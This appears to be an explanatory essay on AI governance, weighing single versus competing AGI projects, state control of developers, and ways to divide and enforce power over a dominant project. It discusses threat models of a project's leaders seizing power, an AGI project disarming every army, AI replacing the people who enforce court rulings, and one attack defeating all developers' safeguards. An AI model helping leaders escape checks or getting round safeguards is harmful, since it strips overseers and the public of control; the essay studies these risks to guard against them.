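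Rising training costs don't make a merger inevitable, though some people think they do. If training a model cost $10 billion and the market brought in $25 billion, two companies could each train one, split the revenue evenly, and still make a profit. Higher costs may leave room for only a few developers, but not necessarily for only one.

Forethought also describes mixed arrangements. One project could do only the first, most expensive stage of training and the safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. Or several developers could keep building, but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. Without competitors who could take its customers, a monopoly would sell good models only because a rule required it to, and its leaders might be able to change that rule.

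### How many of the rivals are independent?

Rivals can resist a seizure of power if they see it coming, but they can't recall a virus that one of them has helped somebody release. Some made-up numbers illustrate what the two sides disagree about. Suppose each project has a 2% chance of an irreversible accident and a 10% chance that its leaders try to seize power. With a single project, no rival can resist them, so the risk of a successful seizure is 10%. With four projects, if each of the other three has a 70% chance of stopping an attempt, the risk of a successful seizure falls to about 1.1%, but the risk of an accident rises from 2% to almost 8%.

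This assumes that the four projects are really separate. If there is a chance *s* that they act as one when it matters, the risk of a successful seizure becomes

10% × s + 1.1% × (1 − s).

With *s* at one-half, it is about 5.5%. The risk of an accident stays at almost 8%, because four projects are still training models. Rivals that compete on speed but obey the same ruler carry much of the danger of both a race and a monopoly.

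Competing AI developers could end up acting as one if they merge, collude, or all fall under the control of one state. The last seems most likely. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) notes that a government has much more force than any company on its territory, can watch what the company does, and can take it over once it becomes too powerful. The paper predicts that the government will do this if a private developer is the first to build AGI. In 2026 the US government threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act and later forced it to switch off a model by sending a single letter. It could have done the same to OpenAI or Google.

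The index used to measure Europe's political division gives a rough idea of how much state control over AI developers concentrates power. Five equally capable developers have a score of 0.2 if they are independent. But if four are American and one is Chinese, and each state can command its own, the score is 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68, which is equivalent to about one and a half independent powers.

Competing AI developers can also have the same weaknesses, even when no one controls them all. Mehta (2026) warns in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that a trick for getting around one developer's safeguards may work on similar systems at other developers before any of them can respond. If the same attack could defeat every developer's systems, no developer can be relied on to stop it.

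Still, several companies under one state are more independent than one project inside its government. To control four companies, a president would have to give orders to four sets of managers, any of whom could resign, sue or tell the press. When the Pentagon tried to isolate Anthropic, other developers objected and a judge blocked part of the attempt. If Anthropic had been a government project, the government would probably have quietly dismissed its head.

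### Dividing power where nobody can leave

If one authority is necessary, the people under it will need protection that doesn't depend on being able to leave. Madison faced the same problem in designing a government for people who mostly couldn't leave, and his answer was to divide its power. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose applying separated powers and federalism to AI, but note that this assumes a state whose institutions can already share power.

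Forethought considers how to divide power within a single AGI project. If AI starts to improve itself very quickly, the first project to build AGI might get so far ahead that it could disarm every army and become a world government in practice, even if no one had planned it. Forethought's tentative recommendations are for that case. A group of democracies would run the project, so that if one became authoritarian, the others could resist. Their agreement would expire after a set number of years, as the first agreement on the satellite organisation Intelsat did, and the members would then have to negotiate a new one.

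Votes are hard to allocate fairly. With one vote per country, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. With one vote per person, a country could take over by creating millions of digital citizens. Forethought therefore suggests giving each country a fixed voting weight based partly on its population. But after a century of uneven growth, these weights might be as unfair as the alternatives.

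Countries outside the group would get benefits and promises that the project will respect their sovereignty, but no vote. Forethought defends this partly by arguing that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while going on to all eight billion multiplies it only by 80. But more than seven billion people would still be left out, unable to leave the arrangement and with little say in it. They could not rely much on the project's promises if it no longer needed anything they have.

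Giving each member a veto can also block necessary action. Suppose three governments run the project, and each has a 10% chance of becoming abusive and a 20% chance of blocking something the public needs. If these chances are independent, there is only a 0.1% chance that all three become abusive, but also only a 51% chance that all three agree to a necessary step. The members could reduce this problem by making it easy to stop things and hard to start them. For example, any one government could halt a training run for a month, but all three would have to agree before the project used force or expanded its powers. Because a single member could abuse its right to halt, each halt would need a time limit and a quick appeal to a court.

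Mehta proposes a looser arrangement, modelled on the bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Under those rules, a committee in Basel sets common standards and each country's supervisor applies them. For AI, a single coordinator in each country would receive reports of dangerous abilities, thefts and loss of control, and send them to expert groups that can respond. Safeguards would tighten automatically when AI advanced quickly. There would still be several developers and no world regulator.

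Mehta also limits what the coordinator can do. The expert groups would be independent of the developer that filed a report. The coordinator would have to respond publicly to a published measure of how fast AI is advancing, although it could still decide how strict to be. This would make it harder for an official to tighten the rules for one disliked company in the name of caution. The plan would begin as a voluntary pilot, because the American agencies Mehta has in mind can't yet require such reports. Since each country would apply the standards itself, Basel's approach wouldn't stop a government that had decided to race.

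All these limits work only if somebody enforces them. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks and balances. When a court rules against a government, officials normally carry out the judgment, and soldiers refuse to help a president who defies it. If the project has replaced those people with AI that obeys its leaders, the court may have nobody to enforce its ruling.

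A veto is more credible if its holder controls something the project can't run without. The Dutch government, for example, could stop exports of ASML's machines, and other countries could withhold their parts of the chip supply chain until they got access to the model. A project that included every country in the chain would be better protected against foreign threats, but no outsider could cut off its supplies. To preserve a check on the project, its members would have to keep the chip factories, power stations and model weights under the control of different governments, and keep people in charge of the off switches.
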